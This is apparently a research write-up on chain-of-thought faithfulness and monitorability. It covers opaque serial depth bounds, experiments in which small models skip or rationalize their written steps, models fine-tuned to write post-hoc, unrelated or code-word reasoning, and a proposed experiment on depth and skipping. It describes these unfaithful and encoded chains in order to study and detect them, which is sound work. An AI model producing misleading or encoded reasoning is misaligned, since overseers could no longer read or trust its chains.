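The result does matter for tests that remove a chain. If accuracy falls when we delete the chain, the model may have lost the content of its steps or only the positions they occupied. Replacing the chain with filler of the same length keeps the positions, so if accuracy still falls, that points to the content.

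### A common measure

Layers are an awkward unit for comparing all these designs, so we return to the operations that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count in their measure, *opaque serial depth*. We draw everything the model does as one circuit, including all the passes that write tokens, and mark the points that a person can read. For an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path with no readable point in between, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function.

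Finding the shallowest circuit is practically impossible, so they count the operations in the network as it stands, which gives an upper bound on that circuit's depth. Their smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four units, and one output.

| | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | multiply, apply the nonlinear function | 2 |
| Second layer | multiply, add four numbers in pairs (two rounds), apply the nonlinear function | 4 |
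| Output | multiply, add four numbers in pairs (two rounds) | 3 |

The total is 9. For Gemma 3 1B, the same method gives a depth bound of 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Adding 300 filler tokens to a 100-token question quadruples T but raises the bound by only 16. Writing a chain of thought has a similarly small effect, because every token is a readable point. A model that passed unreadable vectors from step to step would multiply its depth by the number of steps.

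*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version with a fixed rule for what counts as readable. A token counts if it got its meaning from pretraining on material that people can understand. The developer must not have added new symbols without such a meaning, or trained the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it makes the chain illegible. A developer can therefore calculate the depth before training, but the figure doesn't show whether the finished model's chain is useful to a reader.

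Sheffield and colleagues also count operations differently. One operation may be any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ operations. This allows shorter circuits, so their bound for the same network, Gemma 3 1B, is 1,954 instead of 4,490. We can therefore only compare figures that use the same definition.

The choice of readable points can matter far more. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a whole block of text in up to 48 rounds and passes both tokens and vectors between rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate a bound 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if these intermediate states are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. They lean towards readable because the model performs as well when each vector may represent only a few likely tokens. Sheffield and colleagues classify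 it as a high-depth model.

### A toy model with L layers and R loops

For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and inputs of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximate bound

$$L \cdot \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big).$$

Most of this comes from long sums. Adding d numbers in pairs takes log₂ d rounds, and each layer contains about four such sums in a row, plus one over all S positions. If the model runs its layers R times, we multiply the bound by R. (This is why loops concern people who want to monitor chains of thought, and Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may use them.)

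Kohli and colleagues' models have L = 4 and d = 768. A 16-hop question has 17 tokens, one for the entity and one for each relation. Each layer contributes 4 × 10 + 5 + 17 = 62 operations, so one run through the block takes 248.

| Loops | 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on opaque serial depth | 248 | 1,488 | 1,736 | 1,984 |
| Hops learned | 2 or 3 | 13 | 16 | 16 |

A model with 32 separate layers would have the same bound as a four-layer model run eight times. Forcing the four-layer model to stop after its third layer would lower the bound from 248 to 186. Pavlova and colleagues' method doesn't lower the bound, because their model can still use every layer at any time.

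The bounds are much larger than the number of hops because an ideal circuit needs very few operations for this task. One operation can be any function of two numbers, so a single operation could take an entity and a relation and look up the next entity in the full table of facts. Sixteen hops would then take a depth of 16. A bound of 248 does not rule out 200 hops, yet the model learned two or three. A real transformer uses dozens of operations for the sums inside a single layer, and here it needed about two layers per hop.

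The gap is even wider in pretrained models. The bounds below come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the last row shows what Jin and colleagues measured.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 34 | 48 | 62 |
| Bound on opaque serial depth | 6,206 | 8,754 | 11,662 |
| Lines followed without writing | 2.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 |

These models also use their layers to interpret the prompt and choose the next word, and their training may not have required them to follow many references at once. Training can greatly change a model's reach while barely changing the bound, since the adapter for Qwen3-8B added only a few operations.

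Depth comparisons between different designs also need care. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a routine that rescales 16 numbers at a time accounts for 12,200 operations of depth. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition, because such a small calculation can't contain any serious reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their feed-forward networks for each token, are probably shallower than ordinary ones. But the one they tested had 28 layers, while the Gemma model they compared it with had 48. With the same software, Engels and colleagues got a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and only 13,750 for a larger ordinary version.

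## When a model that could skip its chain does so

A model with enough layers can compute an answer without a chain of thought, but it may still write one first. That chain can relate to the answer in several ways. In the earlier example modulo 97, the prompt is 2×9−19, the correct step is 18−19 and the answer is 96.

- The chain is *used* if the model computes 96 from the step 18−19.
- The chain is *redundant but accurate* if the model computes 96 from the prompt, and the step it wrote happens to be correct as well.
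- The chain is *misleading* if the model writes a wrong step, such as 30−19, and still answers 96 because it computed the answer from the prompt.

A reader can catch a misleading chain by checking the arithmetic, because the step is inconsistent with the answer, but such checks don't detect a redundant chain.

Spare depth does not always lead a model to skip its chain. He and colleagues trained models to add numbers modulo 60 with a chain. The models probably used the chain, although they had enough layers to add the numbers without it.

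### Two rules that fit the same data

Wang and colleagues studied this choice directly by training their three-layer model, which has two attention heads per layer, on two million chains like the one above. Every prompt has the form a×b−c or a×b+c.

A stepwise model computes its answer from the written step, while a skip-step model computes it from the prompt. In clean training data the two answers are always equal, so a model that followed either rule would have a training loss of zero. The loss therefore gives no reason to expect one rule over the other.

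To find out which rule a model has learned, Wang and colleagues replace the first number of the written step with a random one and compare the model's most likely answer before and after. The *interventional non-flip rate* (INR) is the share of prompts for which the answer stays the same. For example, a model whose answer stays the same on two of four prompts has an INR of 2/4 = 0.5.

| Prompt | Written step | Answer | Altered step | New answer |
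|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×9−19 | 18−19 | 96 | 30−19 | 11 |
| 10×10−1 | 3−1 | 2 | 40−1 | 39 |
| 5×20+3 | 3+3 | 6 | 50+3 | 6 |
| 7×8+50 | 56+50 | 9 | 20+50 | 9 |

A skip-step model has an INR of 1. A stepwise model has an INR of about 0.01, because one random number in 97 happens to equal the original.

Their other main measure, the *reasoning inconsistency ratio* (RIR), does not alter anything. It counts the chains in which the model itself wrote a wrong step and still gave the right answer, and comes in two versions:

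$$\mathrm{RIR}_1 = \frac{\text{wrong step, right answer}}{\text{wrong step}}, \qquad \mathrm{RIR}_2 = \frac{\text{wrong step, right answer}}{\text{right answer}}.$$

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 chains contain a wrong step. If 99 of those 100 and 891 of the other 900 end in the right answer, then RIR₁ is 99/100 = 0.99 and RIR₂ is 99/990 = 0.10. These ratios detect only misleading chains. If the model is skip-step, its 891 fully correct chains are redundant, but we would need the INR to detect that.

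After training on clean data, both the INR and the RIR were close to 0. The model took its answers from the written step.

### Why the simpler rule wins

Wang and colleagues attribute this to training favoring simple rules. The stepwise rule applies one operation to two numbers, while the skip-step rule applies two operations to three.

This is plausible because the network gets far more training examples per case for the stepwise rule. The step can take 97 × 97 × 2 = 18,818 forms, so each occurs about 106 times in the training data. The prompt can take about 1.8 million forms, so each occurs about once. Once the network has learned the stepwise rule, its loss on clean data is almost zero, which leaves little training signal to move it toward the other rule.

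To test whether the model was instead relying on whatever comes right before the answer, Wang and colleagues swapped the two expressions, so that the model saw 18−19, wrote 2×9−19 and then answered 96. When they again altered the simpler expression, which was now the prompt, the answer still changed almost every time. The model was still basing its answer on 18−19, not on the longer expression it had just written.

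The model skipped its written step on perfectly clean data. Both versions used a three-layer network and the same expressions. The model took the answer from the written step or the prompt, whichever was easier, and skipped the step when it used the prompt.

The RIR rose to about 1 in the swapped version, but this adds little because even a valid step would usually differ from the reference step. There are 96 pairs of numbers whose product is 18 modulo 97, and a model that starts from 18−19 can only pick one of them, so its step will differ from the reference 95 times out of 96 (99%). The paper's prose reverses the RIR values for the two versions, but its table matches this explanation.

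### Errors in the written steps

To make the two rules compete, Wang and colleagues added errors to the training data but kept the final answers unchanged. Prompt noise, which hurts a skip-step model, replaces a or b with a random number, so 2×50−19 might come with the step 18−19 and the answer 96. Step noise, which hurts a stepwise model, replaces the first number of the step, so 2×9−19 might come with the step 30−19 and the answer 96.

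The experiments covered four levels of prompt noise, from 1% to 50%, and for each of them eight levels of step noise, from 0.1% to 90%. The INR and RIR₁ stayed close to 0 up to a critical level of step noise and then rose steeply. This critical level was higher than the level of prompt noise. When step noise was between the two, the steps were less reliable than the prompt and skipping them would have helped slightly, but the model still worked step by step.

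With 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise, the model went through other behaviors before it ended up skip-step. It learned the format of the chains within the first 1,000 training updates, and next it became stepwise. It then entered a mixed phase, where it gave the right answer if the prompt and the step agreed and spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers if they did not. Finally, it learned to take the answer from the prompt.

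Accuracy does not improve in the mixed phase, but training reduces the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. We can estimate the loss in each phase from the noise levels.

| Phase | Accuracy | Loss on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 90% | 0.77 |
| Mixed | 89% | 0.49 |
| Skip-step | 99% | 0.10 |

In the stepwise phase, the model assigns about 90% probability to the answer that follows from its step and almost none to any other number. The step is wrong in a tenth of the examples, and there the correct answer gets a probability of only about 0.001, for a loss of almost 7. In the mixed phase, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the correct answer when the prompt and step agree. When they disagree, it assigns the correct answer a probability of 1/97, which lowers the loss to 4.6, though the model still gets these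 examples wrong.

This also explains why the model's uncertainty rises for a while even though its loss keeps falling. To do this, the network has to compare the result of the prompt with the result of the step. Wang and colleagues found that its internal vectors began to differ sharply between matching and non-matching chains at about this time. They call this implicit self-verification.

At other noise levels the model stopped earlier. With 10% noise in the prompts and 1% in the steps, it stayed stepwise. With 10% noise in both, it was still in the mixed phase after 62,500 updates. This is suboptimal, because when an equally reliable prompt and step disagree, the ideal prediction gives about half the probability to each of the two candidates, not 1/97 to every number. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was stuck in a local minimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves.

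They conclude that long training may make chains less faithful, though in their experiments this depended on the data. More training led to skipping where errors in the steps made skipping more accurate, but the model kept working step by step where the prompts were noisier than the steps. The timing also varied by chance, as three training sets drawn from the same distribution gave quite different phase boundaries and sometimes a different final phase.

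These runs also show that three layers are enough to skip the written step. The skip-step model answered about 99% of the prompts correctly, so lack of depth does not explain why the model trained on clean data worked stepwise. However, the skip-step model still had the written step in its context. Even if it ignored the content, the extra positions may have given it room for the computation, as filler tokens can. Measuring no-chain accuracy would settle this, but Wang and colleagues did not do so.

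### A harder prompt protects the chain

If training favors the simpler rule, a model should be less likely to skip its chain when skipping requires a more complicated rule. Wang and colleagues tested this with longer prompts of the form (a+b)×c−d, modulo 29. For (3+4)×5−2, the step is 6−2 and the answer is 4. The stepwise rule still takes one operation, but the skip-step rule now takes three.

With 1% prompt noise, models trained on the longer prompts were less likely to skip the written steps, and it took more errors in those steps to make them switch. Saving a lot of work is therefore enough to protect a written step from being skipped, even when the model could do without it.

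Larger models show a similar tendency. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) planted an error in one step of a chain written by Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school math problems and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks.

The continuations that recovered are harder to interpret. In some, the model may have ignored the faulty step, and in others it may have read the step and corrected it without saying so. Jia and Mu used another language model to sort the recoveries, and the share it labeled as silently bypassing the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions.

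### Five layers instead of three

Wang and colleagues also repeated the run with 1% prompt noise and 10% step noise in a five-layer model, changing nothing else. The deeper model switched to skipping much sooner than the three-layer model, which spent far longer in the stepwise and mixed phases. The deeper model's INR dropped sharply and was back at 1 between 5,000 and 10,000 updates, and the temporary rise in uncertainty disappeared.

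When the researchers raised the modulus from 97 to 113, all the phases were visible again in the five-layer model. They take this as a sign that the same dynamics hold at a larger scale. But 113 is only slightly larger than 97, and the three-layer runs varied a good deal from one training set to another, so part of the difference between the two moduli could be chance.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing how depth affects skipping, but it covers only one noise setting, at which the three-layer model also ends up skipping. The five-layer model made the change to skipping faster. We can't tell from this result whether extra layers also lower the critical noise level, or whether a five-layer model would skip on clean data, where the three-layer model does not. The five-layer model also has about two thirds more parameters in its layers, so the speed may come from its overall size,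 not its depth.

When a model has enough layers for both rules, the rule it learns depends on which is easier to learn and which is more accurate on the training data.

### Do shortcuts make a model skip?

Large models sometimes adopt an answer suggested in the prompt and then write reasoning that supports it. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce this with shortcuts, features of the prompt that hint at the answer. They used prompts like (a−b)×c, modulo 38, with the step d×c, where d is a−b. They say the answer is very likely to be 0 if c is 0, 2 or 19, so the model can guess it without working out d.

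They compared prompts with these three values of c with ordinary prompts. In the text, they say the INR is *lower* on the shortcut prompts and interpret this as more skipping, which contradicts their definition, since skipping raises the INR. In the figure caption, they describe a large INR as evidence that the model exploits the shortcut. Their other measures also suggest that it does, since RIR₁ is higher on shortcut prompts and altering the step has a smaller effect. "Lower" is therefore most likely a mistake for "higher".

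But even a higher INR would not show that the model skips. If c is 0, then d×0 is 0 whatever d is. A perfectly stepwise model will give the same answer after we alter d, and the INR will count this as a failure to use the step. For each c, the following table gives the chance that replacing d with a random number leaves the product unchanged. (The chance that the product is 0 happens to be the same.)

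| Value of c | 0 | 2 | 19 | Average of these three | Average of all 38 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 100% | 5% | 50% | 52% | 8% |

A perfectly stepwise model would therefore have an INR of about 0.52 on the shortcut prompts and 0.08 on the full set. The same problem affects RIR₁, because a wrong d often leads to the right product. It also affects the remaining measure, which compares the model's full predictions before and after the change.

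The table also shows that c = 2 is hardly a shortcut. The product is 0 only 5% of the time, less often than for a random c. And c appears in both the prompt and the written step, so a model that reads only the step can exploit it just as easily.

Shortcuts plausibly encourage skipping, since they make the answer easier to get from the prompt, and the swapped chains showed that this ease matters. But this experiment does not establish that they do. A better version would put the hint only in the prompt and alter steps only in ways that change the correct result.

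### Right answers after wrong traces

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) found a mismatch between chains and answers early in training, even though all the training chains were correct. The paper trained 12-layer models on facts about 1,000 invented entities and on questions that combine several facts. One question might ask which of Alice, Bob and Chloe is tallest. The model writes their heights, 65, 72 and 68, and then answers Bob. In another task, the model sorts the names by height. The test questions involved entities that had not appeared in any question that combined facts during training.

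One measure of accuracy counts a response as correct if the answer is right, and a second requires the whole sequence to be right, including every height in the right order. The gap between the two was near zero at first, grew as the model learned the task, and closed late in training. It was larger and lasted longer for questions with more entities.

Pengmei and colleagues interpret the gap as a phase in which the model has found a shortcut to the answer and does not yet follow its chain. A simpler explanation is that some errors in the chain don't change the answer. If the model writes 66 instead of 65 for Alice, the sequence is wrong, but Bob is still the tallest of the three. A model that takes its answer entirely from the written heights would still get this question right, which would add to the gap. With more entities, there are more chances for such errors.

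The results for models without a chain are also evidence against a shortcut. When trained to answer directly, the same network reached 91% on comparisons of three entities but only 18% on sorting three, yet the gap was larger for sorting. Direct sorting is therefore unlikely to explain many of the right answers. Part of the gap for sorting comes from the scoring, since a partly correct list earns partial credit as an answer but none as a full sequence.

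Even for comparisons, a model that skips its chain would have to learn to answer directly surprisingly early. With the most training data, models with a chain reached half of their final accuracy after about 12,000 updates, and models without one took more than 60,000. This isn't conclusive, because training with a chain might also speed up direct answering. A conclusive test would be to alter the heights written in the chain between those two points in training and see whether the answer changes.

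Pengmei and colleagues report that the accuracy of the written values rose faster than that of the answers, so it is also not quite right to say that the answers become correct before the traces do. There can still be a gap, because it counts only the responses with a right answer and a wrong trace, and even more responses can have a right trace and a wrong answer.

They recommend longer training to make traces and answers consistent, while Wang and colleagues warn that longer training can undermine stepwise reasoning. These recommendations apply to different data. When the steps in the training data are correct, more training makes the model better at writing them and doesn't train it to stop using them. When many steps are wrong, more training can teach the model to ignore them.

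### Traces from the wrong maze

In the extreme case, every written step in the training data is wrong. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, the models write a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace lists the squares A* examines and their estimated distances. For one set of models, the researchers shuffled the training traces, pairing each maze with its own correct path but a different maze's trace.

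| Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among the correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | no trace |
| Trace of the same maze, then path | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Trace of another maze, then path | 83.3% | 0% |

The models trained on shuffled traces write misleading chains. Each chain looks like a search of the maze in the prompt, but the search is never valid, and the path that follows is usually right. Because the training traces had nothing to do with the mazes, the models had no reason to learn to derive the path from the trace.

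Yet models trained without any trace did far worse. The unrelated trace might have helped by adding thousands of positions for the network to compute in, as filler tokens do. It might also have helped during training, because predicting traces teaches the model something about how mazes work. Either way, no-chain accuracy alone would have been misleading here. It suggests that the model needs its chain, although the content of the chain contributes nothing. (The path is itself a series of written moves, so even the model without a trace doesn't have to solve the maze in one pass.)

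In a smaller experiment, accuracy fell when a few traces were shuffled and rose again when most were. This resembles the competition between rules in the arithmetic task. The model benefits from using a trace that is usually right and can easily ignore one that is always wrong, but anything in between makes both rules less reliable. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency in the traces matters more than correctness.

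They also continued training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct path. In a model trained on cave-like mazes with correct traces, the share of correct paths rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of those paths with valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. In a model trained on mazes without loops, accuracy rose from 80% to 90% and about 98% of traces remained valid. Rewarding only the answer can therefore make traces less valid, though it didn't in the second model.

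However, an invalid trace is weaker evidence of skipping than an altered step. The checking program rejects a whole trace for a single illegal operation, but a model could make one mistake in a long search and still get the right path from the rest of the trace.

### Models trained to write empty chains

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, produced faulty chains on purpose, to find out whether simple tests could detect them. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on three kinds of puzzles, with 5,000 examples of each. One asks for the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones. They made three faulty versions of the model:

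- The *post-hoc* model gets the correct answer in its prompt and learns to write the usual reasoning anyway.
- The *internalized* model learns to write reasoning about a different kind of puzzle and then give the right answer to the one in the prompt.
- The *encoded* model learns to write its reasoning in a code, with "reef" for "island" and the names of sea creatures for digits.

The tests measure how intervening on the chain changes the probability of the model's answer. The table shows what Liu and colleagues expected.

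| | Remove the chain | Reword the chain | Replace it with unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | falls | stays | falls |
| Post-hoc | stays | no prediction | no prediction |
| Internalized | falls | stays | stays |
| Encoded | falls | falls | falls |

All three tests picked out the model they were meant for as fine-tuning went on, though the effect of rewording faded again in later stages. The scores themselves need some care. If p is the probability of the answer with the chain and q the probability without it, the score for removing the chain is

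$$\frac{\ln p - \ln q}{-(\ln p + \ln q)}.$$

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the score is 0.91, which is correctly high because the chain matters a great deal. But with p = 0.999 and q = 0.99, the score is still 0.82, although the model would almost always give the same answer without the chain. Looking at the two probabilities directly is therefore better for easy questions.

Of the three models, the internalized model is the most like one that skips its chain. Liu and colleagues chose puzzles that another model, Qwen3-4B, solved less than 20% of the time without a chain and more than 90% of the time with one. They found it hard to train the internalized model without losing accuracy. We would expect this if the puzzles are too hard for the model to solve without a chain. Replacing all the reasoning at once also gives the model no intermediate targets to learn from, unlike the gradual removal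 that Deng and colleagues used.

The post-hoc model only had to copy a number from the prompt. Removing its chain made little difference, but the setup nearly guaranteed this result because the prompt in that test still contained the answer. The model rationalizes without using any spare depth to solve the puzzle. A much shallower network could do the same, since copying takes very few layers. A hint in the prompt can therefore make a chain optional at almost any depth, so an experiment meant to make the chain necessary must exclude such hints.

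## Designing an experiment that covers both cases

He and colleagues varied depth and input length without pushing their models to skip the chain of thought. Wang and colleagues applied that pressure, but only on a task with a single written step. The design below is a proposal that combines the two approaches, using published parts. Nobody seems to have run it as a whole, and choices without a named source are suggestions.

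### Nine cells

The task is to multiply n random elements of A₅, with n = 4, 16 or 64. The models have 2, 4 or 8 layers, initially with a width of 512 and eight attention heads per layer. Models of these depths trained by He and colleagues could track about 8, 30 and 110 elements, respectively, without a chain of thought. We would therefore expect the 2-layer model to need a chain for n = 16 and 64, the 4-layer model to need one only for n = 64, and the 8-layer model to need none.

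| | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | optional | needed | needed |
| 4 layers | optional | optional | needed |
| 8 layers | optional | optional | optional, but borderline |

The n = 16 column is the most useful, because the two-layer and four-layer models get the same problems and only the two-layer model should need its chain. Across the four-layer row, the network stays the same and the problems get longer. At n = 4, every model should have more layers than the problems require, so any difference between depths there must be caused by something other than a need for the chain.

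These labels are only predictions. He et al. trained their small models on nothing shorter than eight elements. A model that tracks eight should also manage four, but there are only 60⁴ (about 13 million) four-element inputs. He et al.'s schedule for short inputs uses 1.5 million training sequences, so about 11% of random test problems would already have appeared in training. The experimenter should therefore set the test problems aside before drawing the training set.

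At the other corner, a model with eight layers scored 0.886 on 64 elements, though the line Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own models predicts that eight layers can handle only about 31. The first step is therefore to train models without a chain of thought in every cell, with the running product as a target at every position. The chain counts as optional in a cell if these models reach 90% accuracy, and as needed if they stay below 5%, three times the guessing rate. Cells in between stay out of the main comparison. If the borderline cell is one of them, n = 32 can replace it.

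A low score can also mean that training failed, so a model labeled as needing its chain of thought is worth training a second time. One option is to start with products of two elements and double the length in stages. Another is to have the chain multiply neighboring elements in pairs and hide one level of results at a time, as Huang and colleagues did for parity. If a two-layer model still fails after both, the label is probably correct.

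### One model, two ways of answering

A model trained only to write chains may be unable to answer directly, even if its network is deep enough. It would then have no other way to answer when we put pressure on its chain, and we could mistake its lack of training in direct answers for faithfulness to the chain. This is a real risk because He and colleagues' models learned nothing when the final answer was their only target.

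We should train the main models on both direct answers and chains of thought, with a marker in the prompt that specifies which to produce, as in the mixed training of Tsilivis and colleagues. In both cases, the running products are the targets at the input positions. We can then measure accuracy without a chain on the same weights that produce the chain. This training makes skipping the chain easier than usual, so we should also train a second set of models on chains alone to measure how much the result depends on the mixed training.

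The chains used by He and colleagues end with the answer itself. A better chain stops after the first n − 1 products, so the model needs one more multiplication to give the answer. The earlier example used the moves p, q, p, q, where p shifts the first three letters of ABCDE one place to the right and q shifts the last three. With the shorter chain, the model writes CABDE, CAEBD and ECABD, and then answers ECDAB.

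### Separating depth from size

At a fixed width d, an eight-layer model has four times as many parameters as a two-layer one, so a difference between them could come from size alone. A standard layer has about 4d² parameters in its attention and 8d² in its feed-forward network, so L layers have about 12Ld² plus the embeddings, which is the formula in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). The embeddings add little here because the vocabulary has only about 60 symbols. The table gives the non-embedding parameter counts in millions.

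| | d = 256 | d = 512 | d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 1.6 | 6.3 | 25.2 |
| 4 layers | 3.1 | 12.6 | 50.3 |
| 8 layers | 6.3 | 25.2 | 100.7 |

A two-layer model with d = 512 and an eight-layer model with d = 256 each have 6.3 million parameters. A two-layer model with d = 1,024 and an eight-layer model with d = 512 each have 25.2 million.

Neither comparison isolates depth. Down a column, the deeper model is also larger. In a matched pair, it is also narrower, a limitation that *What's in a Tree?* (2026) acknowledges in its own parameter-matched comparison of models with up to 12 layers. But the larger size should help the deeper model, while the narrower width should hurt it. If the eight-layer model can do without its chain at n = 16 in both comparisons and the two-layer model cannot in either, neither size nor width explains the difference.

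The rows are the second arm of the experiment, which varies width at a fixed depth. This arm matters because width can partly replace depth. For example, a network could multiply 16 elements in two layers by combining them in blocks of four, which takes a table of 13 million entries. Two layers with d = 1,024 might have room for that table, so each width needs its own calibration.

*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) matched parameter counts differently. It kept the vector size and the attention in each layer the same, and made the feed-forward networks narrower to offset the extra layers. With vectors of size 512, feed-forward networks of 5,120, 2,048 and 512 units give models of two, four and eight layers with 12.6 million parameters each. Eight layers is about the limit for this method at this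 size, because Petty and colleagues found that performance suffers once the feed-forward network is narrower than the vectors.

They also dealt with a confound that applies here. Their deeper models were better at predicting text in general, which could have explained their advantage on the test tasks. So they compared models at points in training where the models predicted text equally well, and the deeper ones still did better on the tasks. We should likewise compare how much models use their chains when the models are equally accurate with a chain. Otherwise a deep model may seem to use its chain less only because it is further along in training.

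Two extra layers make the difference between failure and success on 16 elements of A₅, so the experiment should vary depth even though *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that a model's shape hardly matters at a fixed number of parameters. That finding concerns the average loss on ordinary text, which varied by only a few percent across shapes.

### Three kinds of pressure

Models trained on clean data tend to use their chains of thought even when they don't need them. To test whether spare layers let a model skip its chain, we have to add incentives for skipping it, one at a time.

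The first pressure is noise in the written products. Wang and colleagues altered one number in one-step chains. Altering only one product would fail here because the model could skip that step and still use the rest of the chain. If the fifteenth product is wrong, the model can multiply the fourteenth by the last two elements, which takes only two layers.

We can replace all the written products with random elements in about 10% of the training chains and leave the answers correct. Those chains contain no information about the answer, so only a model that can multiply the whole prompt internally gets the answer right. The share of bad chains should be the same at every length. If each product instead had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a chain for 64 elements would contain about six errors, while a chain for four elements would usually contain none.

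The second pressure is a cost for each written token, which requires reinforcement learning. If the model writes T products, its reward could be

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] - \lambda\,\frac{T}{n-1}.$$

With λ = 0.3, a correct answer after a full chain earns a reward of 0.7 at every length. An immediate answer earns 1 if the model can compute it without the chain, and about 0.02 on average if the model has to guess. The model should therefore keep its chain only when it needs one. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) surveys many such penalties, including one that changes with the model's accuracy during training. A fixed penalty is better here because an adaptive one would vary between cells.

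This pressure cannot produce rationalizations, since it rewards models for writing nothing, but it does provide a second measure of how much a model needs its chain of thought. To combine 64 elements, a four-layer model that can combine 30 would have to write only about two products, and a two-layer model about eight. Models trained by He and colleagues failed to learn chains with gaps from examples, so it is an open question whether a reward would teach models to write them.

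The third pressure is a cue, an extra token in the prompt that gives the answer. Copying a token takes a single layer, so the cue makes the chain optional for that input at any depth. With the same weights, a two-layer model with 64 elements needs its chain for a prompt without the cue, but not once the cue is added. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes such a cue as a route from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the chain.

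Half of the training prompts could contain a correct cue. In testing, we would give a wrong cue and see whether the model answers with it or with the product that follows from its chain. We should use only problems that the model solves without a cue, because a model may be more likely to follow a cue when it can't solve the problem. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) found that this kind of filter roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complicated cues but made almost no difference for simple ones.

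The simple cues stated an answer in text around the question, while the model had to work out the answer from the complicated ones. All eleven models tested followed simple cues more often than chance would explain. Most models followed a complicated cue without mentioning it about as rarely as they picked the same option with no cue. How complicated a cue must be to require a chain of thought depends on the model. Most models needed a chain to decode a cue that involved multiplying long numbers, but for Claude Opus 4.8 the chain raised decoding accuracy by at most 12 percentage points.

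A₅ allows a version of this comparison in which the cue is a list of k elements whose product is the answer, so decoding the cue can itself require serial computation. With k = 1, every model can read the answer directly. With k = 16, a four-layer model should be able to compute the product internally, but a two-layer model should not. If this is right, a cue makes the chain of thought optional only when the model can decode the cue internally.

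### What to measure

We measure no-chain accuracy by giving the model the direct-answer marker. To measure its use of the chain, we let it write its products, replace the last one with a different element of A₅, and record its answer. In the example with p, q, p, q, we could change ECABD to BCADE.

| Answer after the change | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| BCEAD | the model applied q to the altered product |
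| ECDAB | the model kept the answer that follows from the prompt |
| anything else | the model noticed a conflict without settling it, or the change disrupted it |

A₅ suits this test because every move can be undone. Applying the same last move to two different products always gives different answers, so a perfectly stepwise model changes its answer whenever the product before that move is changed. The shortcut experiment of Wang and colleagues lacked this property.

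We change the last product because if we changed an earlier one and left the later ones in place, even a stepwise model would give the original answer. To test an earlier product, we have to delete everything after it and let the model continue. This also shows whether the model computes each product from the previous one or from the prompt.

The second row of the table is also ambiguous. A model trained with some random chains might check the products in its chain against the prompt, using them if they fit and ignoring them otherwise. It would keep its answer in this test but might still read its chain on an ordinary problem. The test shows that such a model can fall back on the prompt, which is what the hypothesis is about, but not that it always does.

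Erasing the chain is mainly a check on cells where the model needs it, and accuracy there should fall to about 1.7%. In cells where the chain is optional, a drop may only mean that the input is unfamiliar. Training on some erased chains with correct answers could make such inputs familiar, but it would also encourage the model to skip the chain. Replacing a single product is therefore the better main measure.

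The last measurement is how well a probe can predict the answer before the chain begins. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on language models' internal vectors at the last token before the chain. On most tasks, the probes predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Shifting the vectors along the probe's direction often changed the answer, and far more often than equally large shifts in unrelated directions did.

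In a needed cell, a probe should do no better than guessing. If it does, the prompt is leaking the answer or the calibration was wrong. In an optional cell, the probe should succeed because the running targets train the model to compute the product at the last input position, so its success is only weak evidence of skipping. A causal test uses a second prompt that ends in the same element but has a different product. It copies that prompt's vectors at the last input position into the first run and leaves the written chain unchanged. A stepwise model needs only the last element from that position, so its answer should not change. A model that takes its answer from that position should switch to the second prompt's answer.

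Two precautions come from *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026). It keeps the text of hints out of the probes' input, since the probes could otherwise get the answer directly from the prompt. It also runs permutation tests, which repeat the analysis with shuffled labels to estimate what score chance alone would produce.

### Predictions and refutations

The clearest predictions concern n = 16, where two layers should need the chain and four should not.

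| Pressure | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | follows the altered product | probably follows it too |
| Random products in some chains | follows the altered product | keeps its answer once there is enough noise |
| Cost per written token | keeps writing | answers at once |
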